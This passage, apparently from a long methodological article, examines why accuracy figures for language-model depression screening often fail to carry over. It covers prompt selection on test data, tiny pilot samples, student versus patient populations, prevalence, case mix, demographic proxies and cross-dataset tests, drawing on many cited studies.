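These ceilings are rough estimates. Saidi and colleagues could check their method only on brain-scan models, for which large studies existed. For Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia, the large studies reported accuracies within the predicted intervals. For autism, the method gave a ceiling of 87%, while a study of 1,026 people had reached only 75%. They suggest that the autism model could be improved, but their correction may also have been too small. They excluded the lowest published accuracies as outliers, because their method assumes that nobody publishes accuracies below a sharp threshold.

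### "But nobody trained the model"

Most of this evidence concerns models that researchers trained on their own data. Many researchers now give an LLM a written instruction and the patient's text, with no further training, so overfitting to the sample might seem impossible.

*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) compared an LLM that saw no labelled examples with conventional classifiers trained on 264 to 1,733 patient records for each type of cancer. The LLM's AUC showed no statistically significant difference from that of either of two of the classifiers. Because the LLM had not learned from the labelled records, any quirks in them could not have inflated its result through training.

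But somebody has to write the prompt, and its wording affects performance. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), minimal changes to the instructions shifted performance on a medical dataset. In *ClinicRealm* (2024), an "optimized prompt" often improved the predictions that LLMs made from hospital records. Choosing the prompt that scores best is a simple form of training. If researchers choose it using the same people whose results they report, they are in the same position as the team with ten prompts. The same applies to choosing the model, its version and the threshold, and there can be many options, as with Lin's 880 raters.

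*Prompting is not enough* (2026) reports a study that used language models to measure how far doctors shared decisions with families, in recordings from 19 patients. The researchers developed every version of their system on those recordings, and they acknowledge that their confidence intervals therefore leave out the uncertainty from choosing a model and a prompt. The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals show.

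They also warn about prompts that contain worked examples. In cross-validation, researchers split the patients into groups and test on each group in turn after training on the others. If an example in the prompt comes from a patient in the test group, the prompt contains part of the answer. This can easily happen when a team runs an expensive LLM once, saves its output and reuses it in every round.

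Researchers can avoid most of this by fixing the prompt, model version and threshold before they look at the test results, or by choosing them using data from different people. Neither step reduces the uncertainty from a small sample. If an untrained LLM detects 16 of 20 depressed volunteers, its sensitivity is somewhere between 58% and 92%, as it would be for any other model with that result.

### A perfect score from five patients

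A ChatGPT-based depression test shows what can happen when researchers follow up a very small study. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint by Jin, Bi and colleagues, describes a custom version of ChatGPT that asks open questions based on a seven-item depression questionnaire and scores the answers. The preprint reports an AUC of 1.00.

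The abstract mentions 32 participants, seven of them with depression. Three could not complete the tests, five withdrew, and technical failures ruined the data of another four. That left 20 people with a mean age of 23, of whom 17 were men and five had depression.

An AUC of 1.00 means that all five people with depression scored higher than all 15 others. Random scores would produce this result about once in 15,500 attempts, so the scores do contain information about depression, but how much is uncertain. Newcombe's formula can't measure that uncertainty, because it gives a standard error of zero whenever the AUC is exactly 1. The reported sensitivity of 80% is four people out of five, and its Wilson interval is 38% to 96%. Jin and colleagues wrote that the AUC probably overstated the test's performance and would fall in a larger sample.

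In January 2026, Jin, Hu and colleagues published a study of 115 people under the same title and reported slightly lower accuracy. Twenty-eight of the participants had depression, and the AUC was 0.953 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.00). The test detected 25 of the 28, a sensitivity of 89% (Wilson interval 73% to 96%).

That sensitivity depends on a cut-off of 3, which the researchers chose because it had the highest Youden index in the same 115 people. At the questionnaire's standard cut-off of 4, the test detected 22 of the 28 depressed participants (79%) and wrongly flagged two people instead of ten. The Youden indices were close, at 0.778 for a cut-off of 3 and 0.763 for a cut-off of 4. If just one depressed participant who scored 3 had scored 4, the standard cut-off would have had the higher index, and the reported sensitivity would have been 82%.

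The correlation between the ChatGPT scores and the PHQ-9 changed far more, falling from 0.93 in the pilot to 0.45 in the larger study. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since a rough 95% interval for the pilot's correlation runs from 0.83 to 0.97. The two groups were also very different, which may explain more of it. Women made up 15% of the pilot and 68% of the later study, and for safety reasons the researchers did not invite people with severe depression to the later study.

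## Why can a model validated on students fail with patients?

Patients differ from students in ways that can change a model's results, and recruiting more students doesn't remove those differences. Depression is more common among patients, who are also often more severely ill or have other conditions. They tend to be older and to write differently.

### A study of 6,395 students

*SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on undergraduates at Huangshan University in eastern China. The university invited all 6,596 of its first- to third-year students to fill in questionnaires in autumn 2024, and 97% did so on time. Because the sample includes nearly all of those students, it largely avoids bias from differences between volunteers and everyone else.

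The models had to predict which students scored 53 or more on the Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS), a 20-item questionnaire. Their inputs were each student's age, sex and scores on four other questionnaires, about anxiety, habits of thought and general psychological symptoms. The researchers turned this data into a short written profile for the LLMs. The students wrote nothing, so the study can't show how an LLM handles a student's own words.

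Yang's team tested small, fast versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini with four prompts each, alongside two conventional programs, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees). They trained the conventional programs on first-year students and took the worked examples for the prompts from the same year. They compared all the models on second-years, then tested the two best LLM versions and both conventional programs on 2,258 third-years. Each model flagged students it gave a probability of at least 0.5.

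| Results for third-year students | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, two worked examples | 0.808 | 65% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, four worked examples | 0.820 | 72% | 80% |
| Logistic regression | 0.832 | 78% | 72% |
| XGBoost | 0.835 | 27% | 98% |

XGBoost's low sensitivity comes mostly from its threshold. At 0.5, it would flag 92 of every 1,000 third-years and miss 205 who were above the questionnaire cut-off. With a threshold chosen on first-years, it would miss only 34 but flag 549. When the researchers sent GPT the same profiles ten times, it gave inconsistent answers for 23.6% of third-years, compared with 1.5% for Gemini. GPT's sensitivity was also 13 percentage points higher for women than for men (95% interval 5.5 to 21).

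Sampling error is small here. GPT detected 413 of the 631 third-years above the cut-off, giving a Wilson interval of 62% to 69% for its sensitivity. But Yang and colleagues describe the test on third-years as a within-institution validation, neither external nor temporal. All three year groups attended the same university and answered in the same survey period, and their average ages ranged only from 19.3 to 21.5. The researchers do not claim that the models can diagnose depression or that the results would hold elsewhere.

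### Prevalence

In the invented study, 16 of the 24 flagged students were above the cut-off, so 67% of the flags were correct. This share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on prevalence, the share of people who have the condition:

*PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]*

The table applies the invented model to 1,000 people at a time, keeping its sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 90%.

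| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct | Cleared people who have the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 18% |

In a general population where 5% are depressed, most people the model flagged would not be depressed. In a clinic where half the patients are depressed, a flagged patient would be more likely to be depressed than a flagged student was, but almost one in five of the patients the model cleared would also be depressed.

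Prevalence can vary a lot even within one university. At Huangshan, 16.3% of first-years, 24.4% of second-years and 27.9% of third-years scored above the cut-off. Logistic regression had the same sensitivity in second- and third-years and slightly lower specificity in third-years, but the share of its flags that were correct rose from 49% to 52% because a higher proportion of third-years scored above the cut-off. Calibration also shifted. XGBoost, trained on first-years, predicted risks that were too low on average for the later years.

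### Case mix

The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in a new setting. Often they won't, because some people are easier to classify than others.

Suppose ten of the 20 depressed students in the invented study had mild symptoms and ten had severe symptoms, and the model detected seven of the mild cases and nine of the severe ones. Suppose also that 60 of the other 80 students were well and 20 had anxiety, and the model correctly classified 57 of the well students and 15 of the anxious ones as not depressed. These numbers give the reported sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%.

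If the model is used in a psychiatric clinic where 90% of the depressed patients are severely ill, and it still detects 70% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones, its sensitivity rises to 88%. But if 80% of the clinic's other patients have anxiety, its specificity falls to 79%. With half the patients depressed, 81% of its flags would be correct, compared with 89% in the table. In a general practice where 80% of depressed patients have mild symptoms, the same detection rates would give a sensitivity of 74%.

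So a student sample can make a model look better or worse than it would be with patients, and one measure can improve while the other gets worse. In this example, the model performs equally well on any given kind of person in every setting, and only the mix of people differs. Real patients may also have combinations of illnesses that no student in the sample had, in which case the student sample provides no estimate of how well the model works for them.

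A smaller shift appeared at Huangshan. Yang's team picked thresholds that gave each model a specificity of at least 80% in a subset of first-year students. Among second-year students, the same thresholds gave specificities between 77% and just under 80%, though some of that drop may be due to chance.

### Restricted range

Some models estimate a score, and researchers usually report how closely it correlates with scores on a questionnaire. That correlation depends on how much people in the sample vary. If nearly everyone has mild symptoms, the model's errors are large compared with the small differences between people, which lowers the correlation.

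Let *R* be the correlation in the target population and *u* the standard deviation of the questionnaire scores in the sample divided by their standard deviation in the population. The standard formula for the correlation in the sample is

*r = Ru / √(1 − R² + R²u²)*

With *R* = 0.60 and *u* = 0.60, the correlation among the students is 0.36/√0.7696, or about 0.41. The model would account for 17% of the variation in scores among the students and 36% in the population, with the same typical error in both. The formula assumes that the relation is linear, that the errors are equally large at every severity level, and that the sample differs from the population only because of selection on the questionnaire score.

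Restricted range makes a model look worse in students than it would in patients with a wider spread of symptoms. A model looks better than it would in the target population when researchers recruit severely ill inpatients and healthy volunteers but nobody in between. If the spread in that sample is 1.4 times the target population's, a correlation of 0.60 rises to 0.72.

The formula can also test whether restricted range explains a drop in correlation. The ChatGPT-based test of Jin and colleagues had a correlation of 0.93 with the PHQ-9 in their pilot but 0.45 in their later study, which left out people with severe depression. For restricted range alone to cause this drop, the spread of scores in the later study would have to be about a fifth of the spread in the pilot. That is hard to believe when about a quarter of the later participants had depression, so something else must have contributed.

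*Do Student Samples Provide an Accurate Estimate of the General Public?* (Hanel and Vione, 2016) compared students with the general public in 59 countries on 12 measures of personality and attitudes, and found that students varied as much as everyone else. The study did not measure depression, but its result is a good reason to check a student sample's standard deviation before assuming that the sample's range is restricted.

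### A questionnaire score is not a diagnosis

Many student studies use a questionnaire cut-off as the reference standard, while a clinic wants to know what a clinician would find in an interview.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students would be diagnosed with depression in an interview, and that a questionnaire has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% for that diagnosis. Then 85 of the depressed students and 135 of the other 900 score above the cut-off. A model that reproduced the questionnaire's results perfectly would have a reported accuracy of 100%, yet 61% of the students it flagged would not have depression.

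A model validated on students can fail with patients because physical illness causes some of the same symptoms as depression. The PHQ-9 asks about sleep, tiredness and appetite. Someone having chemotherapy who has trouble with all three nearly every day scores 9 on those items alone, one point below the usual cut-off.

A model's accuracy also depends on the source of the text. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) compares "mirror" tests, in which the model reads answers to questions from the same diagnostic framework that defines the outcome, with tests in which it must infer symptoms from people's broader accounts of their lives. Models can perform almost perfectly on mirror tests, but they were less accurate on the second kind, which the researchers consider more relevant to clinics. The researchers take the near-perfect results as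 a sign of reliability, meaning that two readings of much the same material agree, not as evidence that the model can detect depression in general.

Yang's team kept the SDS and the depression part of a general symptom questionnaire out of the profiles, but the anxiety score given to the models still correlated with the SDS at 0.60. Each student filled in both forms in the same survey, and anyone who tends to choose high answers would presumably have done so on both.

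In their review of text-based depression screening, Zhang et al. (2026) criticise earlier reviews for including studies with weak or inconsistent labels. A few studies offer better evidence. In *Large language models for depression assessment from brief daily diaries*, a preprint, LLM ratings of spoken diaries correlated with depression severity in a clinical interview (0.53, 95% interval 0.35 to 0.68). The ratings also helped predict the interview results after the researchers controlled for participants' own questionnaire answers. An LLM can apparently detect something about depression that a questionnaire misses, which researchers can only establish by comparing both with an interview.

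### Language

A student might write "I've been really depressed since January", while an equally depressed older patient might mention sleeping badly and no longer going to choir. A model that relies on the word "depressed" would detect depression only in the student.

Students also read better than most people. Wild, Kyröläinen and Kuperman (2022), in *How representative are student convenience samples?*, used an international survey of adult skills to compare students' literacy with that of the general population aged 16 to 65. In the median country of 32, students scored 0.56 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student reads better than about 71% of the population. The gap between students and other people aged 16 to 25 was almost the same, at 0.55, so youth doesn't explain it. Although these scores measure reading rather than writing, a model validated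 on students has probably been tested on few texts by people who find writing difficult.

Men and women may also reveal depression differently. In *Text-Based Detection of the Risk of Depression*, Czech researchers analysed informal texts about a holiday. The most useful features were the ratios of pronouns and verbs to nouns for men, and sentence complexity and the amount of punctuation for women. The researchers did not check these models on separate data, so these particular features may have stood out by chance. If the difference is real, a sample that is 78% women, like the one in the invented study, mostly tests whether a model can detect depression in women. The researchers also advise against applying their findings to non-Slavonic languages.

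Some signals may carry over between languages. *This and that in depression* describes a task in which people choose a demonstrative, such as "this" or "that", for each noun in a series. A model trained on data from seven languages could predict self-reported depression from these choices. However, some languages supplied far more of the data than others, so the overall result is weak evidence about the languages with little data.

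Vocabulary depends on the setting too. In *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues mention "sewer slide", which people write on social media in place of "suicide" to get past automatic filters. A model tested only on clinic notes might take it literally. *Precise language responses versus easy rating scales* refers to unpublished work in which models trained on older people carried over to younger people better than models trained on younger people carried over to older people. Studies that start with students and move to older patients go in the less successful direction.

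### Proxies

A model may also predict depression from signs of something else. Suppose 30% of women and 15% of men are depressed, and a model has learned only to recognise women's writing and flags all of it. Among 100 women and 100 men, it would detect 30 of the 45 depressed people and correctly clear 85 of the other 155. Its AUC would be 0.61, which is better than guessing. In a clinic where half of the women and half of the men are depressed, its AUC would be 0.50.

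In an unpublished working draft, Plank and colleagues explain why this can easily happen. Their argument doesn't depend on the draft's results. Researchers usually train a model to predict questionnaire scores as accurately as possible, so it uses any information that helps. Age, gender, income and education are all related to depression, and all affect how people write. Grammatical errors, for instance, might indicate how long someone spent in school. Plank's team compares such a model to a depression questionnaire that includes gender as an item because women are diagnosed more often. The item would improve the prediction even though gender isn't a symptom of depression.

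The usual checks don't reveal the problem. Researchers check whether a model's scores correlate with questionnaires, diagnoses or doctor visits, but a proxy for gender or income may correlate with all of these. They also list the individual words associated with high scores, but such a list leaves out grammar and everything else that depends on how words combine.

A simple test is to see how well age and gender predict depression on their own. In *Inferring Depression and Its Semantic Underpinnings from Simple Lexical Choices*, which used the same "this" or "that" task, a model based on people's choices was right 62% of the time, compared with 59% for a model based only on age and gender and 55% for a random baseline. Combining choices with demographics gave 65%, so the choices probably contained a little information beyond age and gender.

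At Huangshan, conventional models that used only age and sex had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the full models. Age and sex therefore explain almost none of the performance there. But the students were too close in age for age to predict much, and the dataset did not include income or field of study.

Reliance on proxies is only one possible reason a model does worse in a new setting. Plank's team points out that people may also express depression differently there, so a model that measured the right thing in the original setting could still fail in the new one. Researchers can't tell from the drop in performance alone which reason is responsible, and the team's own tests across settings had mixed results.

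Proxies can be acceptable. Plank and colleagues consider it legitimate for a screening tool to use any information that improves its predictions, as long as it is used only in a standardised setting with plenty of good data. A university that screens its own students might reasonably accept such a tool. A hospital that adopts it would be relying on gender, income and depression being related in the same way among its patients as among the students.

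### The older argument about student samples

In 1986, Sears called students a "narrow data base" for psychology. Critics later extended the complaint to "WEIRD" samples, which are drawn from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

The evidence on how much students differ from the general public is mixed. Hanel and Vione compared 6,352 students with 78,385 other people from the World Values Survey, testing one measure in one country at a time. Of the 537 comparisons, 60% favoured no difference between the groups and 33% favoured a difference. The direction of the differences was hard to predict, as students were less conscientious than the public in Brazil, China and Germany but more conscientious in Colombia and Pakistan. Two measures of national culture explained almost none of this variation, so researchers can't simply apply a correction to student results.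 The personality measures were crude, with two questions per trait.

*Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, an experiment on students in Finland and the United States, cites research that found students and non-students more alike than different in their political views, media use and social trust. The paper adds that using students makes comparisons between countries cleaner, because they are similar in age and education. For language models, though, the large literacy gap that Wild and colleagues found is more relevant than political views.

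Students can differ from the public without spoiling an experiment. Druckman and Kam (2009) defend student samples on these grounds in *Students as Experimental Participants*. Suppose a treatment's effect is *b* + *dZ*, where *Z* is a characteristic such as age and *d* is how much the effect changes with it. If *d* is zero, students and pensioners will show the same effect, however much they differ in other respects, but if *d* is not zero, a student sample can mislead. Druckman and Kam concluded from simulations that the situations in which student samples distort conclusions about cause and effect are relatively rare.

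Student samples are easier to defend in experiments than in accuracy studies. An experiment compares two groups from the same sample, so anything that raises or lowers both groups' results equally cancels out. Sensitivity is measured only in people who have the condition, so there is no comparison group to cancel such effects. If a model misses mild cases, its sensitivity will be lower wherever mild cases are more common. Its positive predictive value will also change with prevalence, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

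### In defence of narrow samples

Some research doesn't need a representative sample. In 1983, the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault experiments for failing to generalise when the researchers never meant them to. An experiment may test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does.

A narrow sample may be enough to test whether something is technically feasible, which Bucher and colleagues found was the aim of most studies in their review. For example, if the choice between "this" and "that" contains any information about depression, a few hundred students may be enough to show it. Students may also be enough to test a theory that depressed people use more words of a certain kind. If depressed students don't use more of those words, the theory is wrong or at least incomplete.

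Mook also thought that an artificial sample could sometimes strengthen a conclusion. If a model can't tell severely depressed students from healthy ones when all of them write fluently, it is unlikely to detect depression in patients who have several illnesses. This inference holds only if the students are easier to classify than the patients. If the students all have mild symptoms, the model may fail just because they differ too little in severity.

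An estimate of accuracy from students should carry over to patients if people's words relate to their depression in the same way in both groups and the case mix is similar. To rely on that, someone has to test the model on patients, or at least give a reason to expect no difference.

How much a narrow sample matters depends on the claim. Loyka et al. (2020) argue that applied psychologists, who want their results to be useful in practice, should check whether those results hold for other populations, settings, outcomes and periods of time. Tal Yarkoni argues more broadly, in an abstract reproduced in *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, that psychology researchers often state conclusions that cover far more people and situations than their statistics do. The claim that a model "detects depression" is a clear example when the data come from 100 students.

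In *Beyond rating scales*, Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz (2024) think the evidence shows that LLMs as a class can assess mental health as well as rating scales do, or better. But they knew of no individual model that researchers had validated across multiple populations or conditions, and they want each model tested on the people and in the setting it is meant for.

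## What happened when models were tested on different people?

Some researchers have tested models on people who differ from those whose data were used to build them, with results ranging from near-total failure to no measurable loss in performance. In several of these tests, performance depended more on who was in the new sample than on who was in the original one.

### Black and White Facebook users

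In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores from Black and White English speakers in the United States. Only about a fifth of the people they recruited were Black, so they selected White participants to match the Black participants on gender and age group. This left 868 people, 434 in each group. About three quarters were women, and the average score indicated mild symptoms. The groups wrote similar amounts, with a median of about 14,300 words for White users and 12,600 for Black users.

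The researchers trained one model on White users and another on Black users to predict PHQ-9 scores from words, phrases and topics. They then tested each model on held-out people from both groups. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White users | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Trained on Black users | 0.204 | 0.126 |

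The model trained on White users accounted for about 15% of the variation in White users' scores but less than 2% in Black users' scores. A second model, trained on Black users, had an equally low correlation in Black users, which suggests that the lack of Black users in the first model's training data was not the only problem. The second model did slightly better on White users than on Black users, though that difference could be due to chance.

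Sampling error does not explain the main gap. With 434 people in each test group, a rough 95% interval is 0.31 to 0.47 for the correlation of 0.392, and 0.03 to 0.22 for the correlation of 0.126. The researchers repeated the experiment with BERT and found the same pattern. Both BERT models did worst on Black users, and the one trained on Black users had a correlation of only 0.058 for that group, which was not statistically different from zero.

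Adding a missing group to the training data therefore may not fix a model. More data might still help, since the researchers trained the two models separately and did not report one trained on everyone. But the same amount of text was enough to produce a moderate correlation in White users.

This is partly because some well-known signs of depression appeared in only one group. White users with more severe depression used "I", "me" and "my" more often. Black users used these words more overall, but no more when they were depressed. Topics such as self-criticism and worthlessness also became more common with depression only in White users. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression in Black users may show in other features of language, such as tone of voice or speed of speech, or may not show in language at all.

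Other explanations are less convincing. Rai and colleagues cite evidence that the PHQ-9 measures depression in the same way across racial groups, so the reference standard probably doesn't explain the difference. Restricted range is also an unlikely explanation. It could lower the correlation from 0.392 to 0.132 by itself only if Black users' scores had less than a third of the spread of White users' scores.

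These models are much older than today's LLMs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer models across ages, genders, languages or datasets, but none reported results by race, so they can't show whether the gap has closed.

### Age, gender and language

*Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and an early version of Meta's LLaMA, could predict from a transcript whether the speaker had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The speakers were people with major depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam, recorded talking about something they were looking forward to in the coming week. The transcripts averaged only about 30 words.

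The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 50% is no better than guessing. They first tested the models on data with equal numbers of high and low scorers, then on data that also had equal numbers of men and women and of people in each age group. These are the averages across the seven models:

| Language | Balanced for severity only | Also balanced for age and gender |
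|---|---|---|
| English | 62% | 58% |
| Spanish | 68% | 57% |
| Dutch | 61% | 55% |

The models may have done better on the first version because they could use age or gender as a proxy for depression, which balancing the data prevents. In the full Spanish dataset, women provided 69% of the recordings with high scores and 54% of those with low scores. In the English and Dutch data, the high scorers were on average six to eight years younger than the low scorers.

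The tests were too small to support much more than that. The researchers report that each experiment used 208 samples and held out 15%, or about 31, for testing. A balanced accuracy of 60% on 31 samples is uncertain by about 17 percentage points in either direction, though averaging five runs reduced this somewhat. The researchers also report a gap of about 20 points between men and women for a version of BERT trained on Reddit posts about mental health. If half the test samples came from women, that gap would be about three recordings. The gender gap that Yang's team found at Huangshan is based on far more people.

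Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that the models generally did best in English, which is true of the fully balanced data, but six of the seven models did better in Spanish when the data were balanced only for severity. The study also doesn't show whether a model trained on English speakers would work on Spanish speakers, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same language, or on all three together. Balancing the data for ethnicity and education as well would have left too few samples, so the researchers didn't include them.

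### Two studies of patients, with opposite results

Two of the largest tests across different groups of patients used questionnaires, medical histories and similar data rather than language. They are still relevant because moving from one group of patients to another is also a problem for language models, and because the two studies reached opposite conclusions.

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. They had data on 1,513 patients from five international trials: one of teenagers, one of older adults, one of people in their first episode and two of adults with chronic illness. The models used 217 variables, including symptom scores, psychiatric history and blood tests.

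| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The abstract contrasts "high accuracy" within a trial with chance performance elsewhere, but the high figure, 0.72, comes from testing each model on its own training patients. Accuracy fell to 0.60 on held-out patients from the same trial and to 0.54 on patients from outside it. Two thirds of the drop was therefore ordinary overfitting, but the last six percentage points were enough to leave most of the models no better than chance.

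Training on four trials instead of one gave the models more patients and more variety but did not help. The models also generalized poorly between the most similar trials. In Psychiatry Online's *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud said that people had been too enthusiastic about models built on small samples because the models were new.

A year later, Richter, Emden and colleagues (2025) reported a success in *Generalizability of clinical prediction models in mental health*. They studied 3,021 people with a current or past diagnosis of depression, in ten samples, mostly from Germany. They built a model on 366 inpatients in research studies in Münster. They started with 76 variables and kept the five that mattered most: overall functioning, extraversion, neuroticism, emotional abuse in childhood and somatisation (bodily symptoms such as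 aches or dizziness).

They then used the model to estimate the severity of depression in the other nine samples. The average correlation was 0.60, about the same as the 0.57 for their original 76-variable model within the Münster sample. Correlations ranged from 0.48 in a general-population sample to 0.73 among routine inpatients at the same hospital. They also report 0.60 as an accuracy of 80%, but they calculated that number with a conversion formula (50 + 50*r*) and did not count correct classifications.

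Only two of the nine samples had data on all five variables. When a variable was missing, the researchers gave everyone in that sample the median value from the training data. In one group of 252 outpatients, somatisation was the only variable available, so only differences in somatisation could make the model's estimates differ between people. The correlation of 0.50 in this group shows that people with more bodily symptoms also had higher depression scores. It provides no evidence that the five variables work together in the same way in new patients.

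### Why one model held and the others did not

The most important difference is probably what the models had to predict. Richter and colleagues estimated how depressed people were at the time. Someone who is severely depressed is likely to be functioning badly, in Münster or anywhere else. Chekroud and colleagues predicted whether people would recover, which also depends on the treatment and what happens to them in the following weeks.

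Some results from Richter's team support this explanation, because they were much less consistent when the question was harder. When the team used the same model to predict depression after treatment, the correlation fell to 0.50 overall, and to 0.20 in the outpatient group whose treatment had lasted longest, about 20 months on average. They also trained a new model to identify patients who were severely depressed both before and after treatment. At sites left out of the training, its balanced accuracy averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.86.

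The number of variables may matter too. A model with five variables has fewer ways to fit chance patterns than one with 217, especially when some of the trials were small (the trial of older adults had 99 patients). But this can't be the whole explanation, since Chekroud's models were also less accurate on patients in other trials than on held-out patients in the same trial.

The two teams also measured performance differently. A correlation, like an AUC, doesn't change if all the estimates shift by the same amount, but balanced accuracy can fall if the threshold no longer suits the new patients. Remission rates in the schizophrenia trials ranged from 24% among older adults to 47% among first-episode patients, so a threshold that suited one trial might not suit another. But Chekroud's team found the same pattern when they predicted the percentage change in symptoms, which needs no threshold,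 so the choice of measure is at most part of the reason.

Most language models for depression estimate its current severity, as Richter's model does, which is some reason to expect them to generalize better than models that predict recovery. Neither study can show whether they do, because people's speech may vary more between settings than their questionnaire answers do.

### From Korean memories to American interviews

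In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a language model on two outside datasets. They built it from recordings of 3,699 people at two Korean hospitals, each describing one happy and one painful memory. Two thirds were women, and 59% were 60 or older. They trained GPT-4.1 and other LLMs to predict PHQ-9 scores using data from 80% of these people, and kept the remaining 740 for testing.

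The first outside dataset came from 265 workers at Korean call centres and a public agency, who recorded their mood and stress three times a day for two weeks. Only two of them were 60 or older. The second dataset was DAIC-WOZ, the 189 American interviews with the animated interviewer Ellie. The table gives GPT-4.1's AUCs, before and after training, for detecting a score of 10 or more.

| Test data | Before training | After training | Gain |
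|---|---|---|---|
| 740 held-out people from the Korean hospitals | 0.724 | 0.835 | 0.111 |
| 265 Korean workers | 0.784 | 0.830 | 0.046 |
| 189 American interviewees | 0.875 | 0.880 | 0.005 |

The model appears to have done as well on younger workers as on the hospital sample, and even better on people in another country who spoke another language. However, its AUCs after training are close enough that the differences could be due to chance, with approximate intervals of 0.79 to 0.88, 0.76 to 0.90 and 0.83 to 0.93 by Newcombe's formula.

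Training on 2,959 Koreans helped the model mainly with other people from the same hospitals. The benefit shrank as the test data became less like the training data, and it almost disappeared on the American interviews. Without a scoring method that the researchers had added, the trained model's AUC on those interviews was 0.861, lower than that of GPT-4.1 without this training, so the general-purpose LLM could already detect depression in them.

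The interviews were also easier to classify. Moon and colleagues found that DAIC-WOZ had the clearest separation between the words behind "depressed" and "not depressed" predictions, because clinical interviews often contain direct statements about symptoms, such as "difficulty sleeping". A description of a happy childhood memory gives a model much less evidence. A higher AUC on a new dataset may therefore mean that its participants talked more openly about their symptoms, so it is weak evidence that the model suits that population.

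### Three kinds of text

Plank's team tested this more directly in the same unpublished draft that warns about proxies. Their three datasets covered 1,181 people. In the first, 500 participants recruited online described their depression or worry in their own words. The second contained posts by 80 Reddit users from eRisk. In the third, 601 outpatients at a German clinic wrote about their problems, their causes of stress and how their difficulties developed.

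The researchers built a model on each of the three datasets and tested it on all three. When they tested a model on its own dataset, they used people held out from training. The table gives the correlations between the models' predictions and questionnaire scores for their standard type of model.

| | Tested on symptom descriptions | Tested on Reddit posts | Tested on clinic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
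| Built on symptom descriptions | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Built on Reddit posts | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Built on clinic texts | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

All three models did best on the symptom descriptions, including the two trained on other texts. All three did poorly on the clinic texts, and even the model trained on those patients reached only 0.26. As with Rai's Black participants, training on data from the same group did not solve the problem. Restricted range probably doesn't explain why the clinic texts were harder than the Reddit posts, since depression scores varied by the same amount in both groups.

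Training on Reddit posts gave a worse result on Reddit users than training on symptom descriptions. With only 80 Reddit users, the difference could be chance, or the sample may have been too small to train a model. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that data from the most similar setting is always best for training. A larger set of texts that deal directly with the condition may be more useful.

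Plank and colleagues write that the model built on symptom descriptions had no detectable loss when it moved to other data, although its correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.19. They were comparing it with a method that needs no training and scores a text by how similar its meaning is to the items of a depression questionnaire. That method reached only 0.17 on the clinic texts. But a correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in patients' scores, which is too little to help a clinician assess one patient.

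The clinic texts were in German and the other datasets were in English, the outpatients were seeking treatment, and each group had a different reason to write. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the questions people were answering. Separating them would require giving patients and non-patients the same question in the same language.

### What a pooled average leaves out

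Models are still rarely tested on outside data. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang and Zhang, February 2026) is a meta-analysis of models whose reference standard was a clinician's diagnosis or the PHQ-9. It covers 15 models from 11 studies, selected from 3,067 screened records. The median sample was 110 people. All 15 results came from some form of cross-validation rather than from outside data.

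The pooled correlation was 0.605, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.69. This is almost the same as Richter's 0.60, but only Richter's figure comes from new samples.

The meta-analysis also gives a 95% prediction interval of 0.14 to 0.85. The confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average of all such studies, while the prediction interval estimates where the true result of one new study would fall. The prediction interval is much wider because the studies differ so much from each other. A clinic that builds a model of this kind could end up with one that is nearly useless or one that is excellent. This range does not include the further loss from using a finished model on a different population, because all the studies tested their models on the same sort of people they were built on.

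Berisha's team found signs in their review of dementia research that smaller studies had better results. Zhang and Zhang found no such trend, but they would have had little chance of detecting one with 15 models, only two of which involved more than 350 people.

### A second test set from the same corpus

*Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model* (Lee, Han and Woo, 2026) used DAIC-WOZ, a foreign dataset for Moon's team, as its training data. An LLM read each interview and scored it from 0 to 10 on 23 questions, such as how much the person expressed trouble sleeping. A simple regression then turned these scores into an estimated PHQ-8 score.

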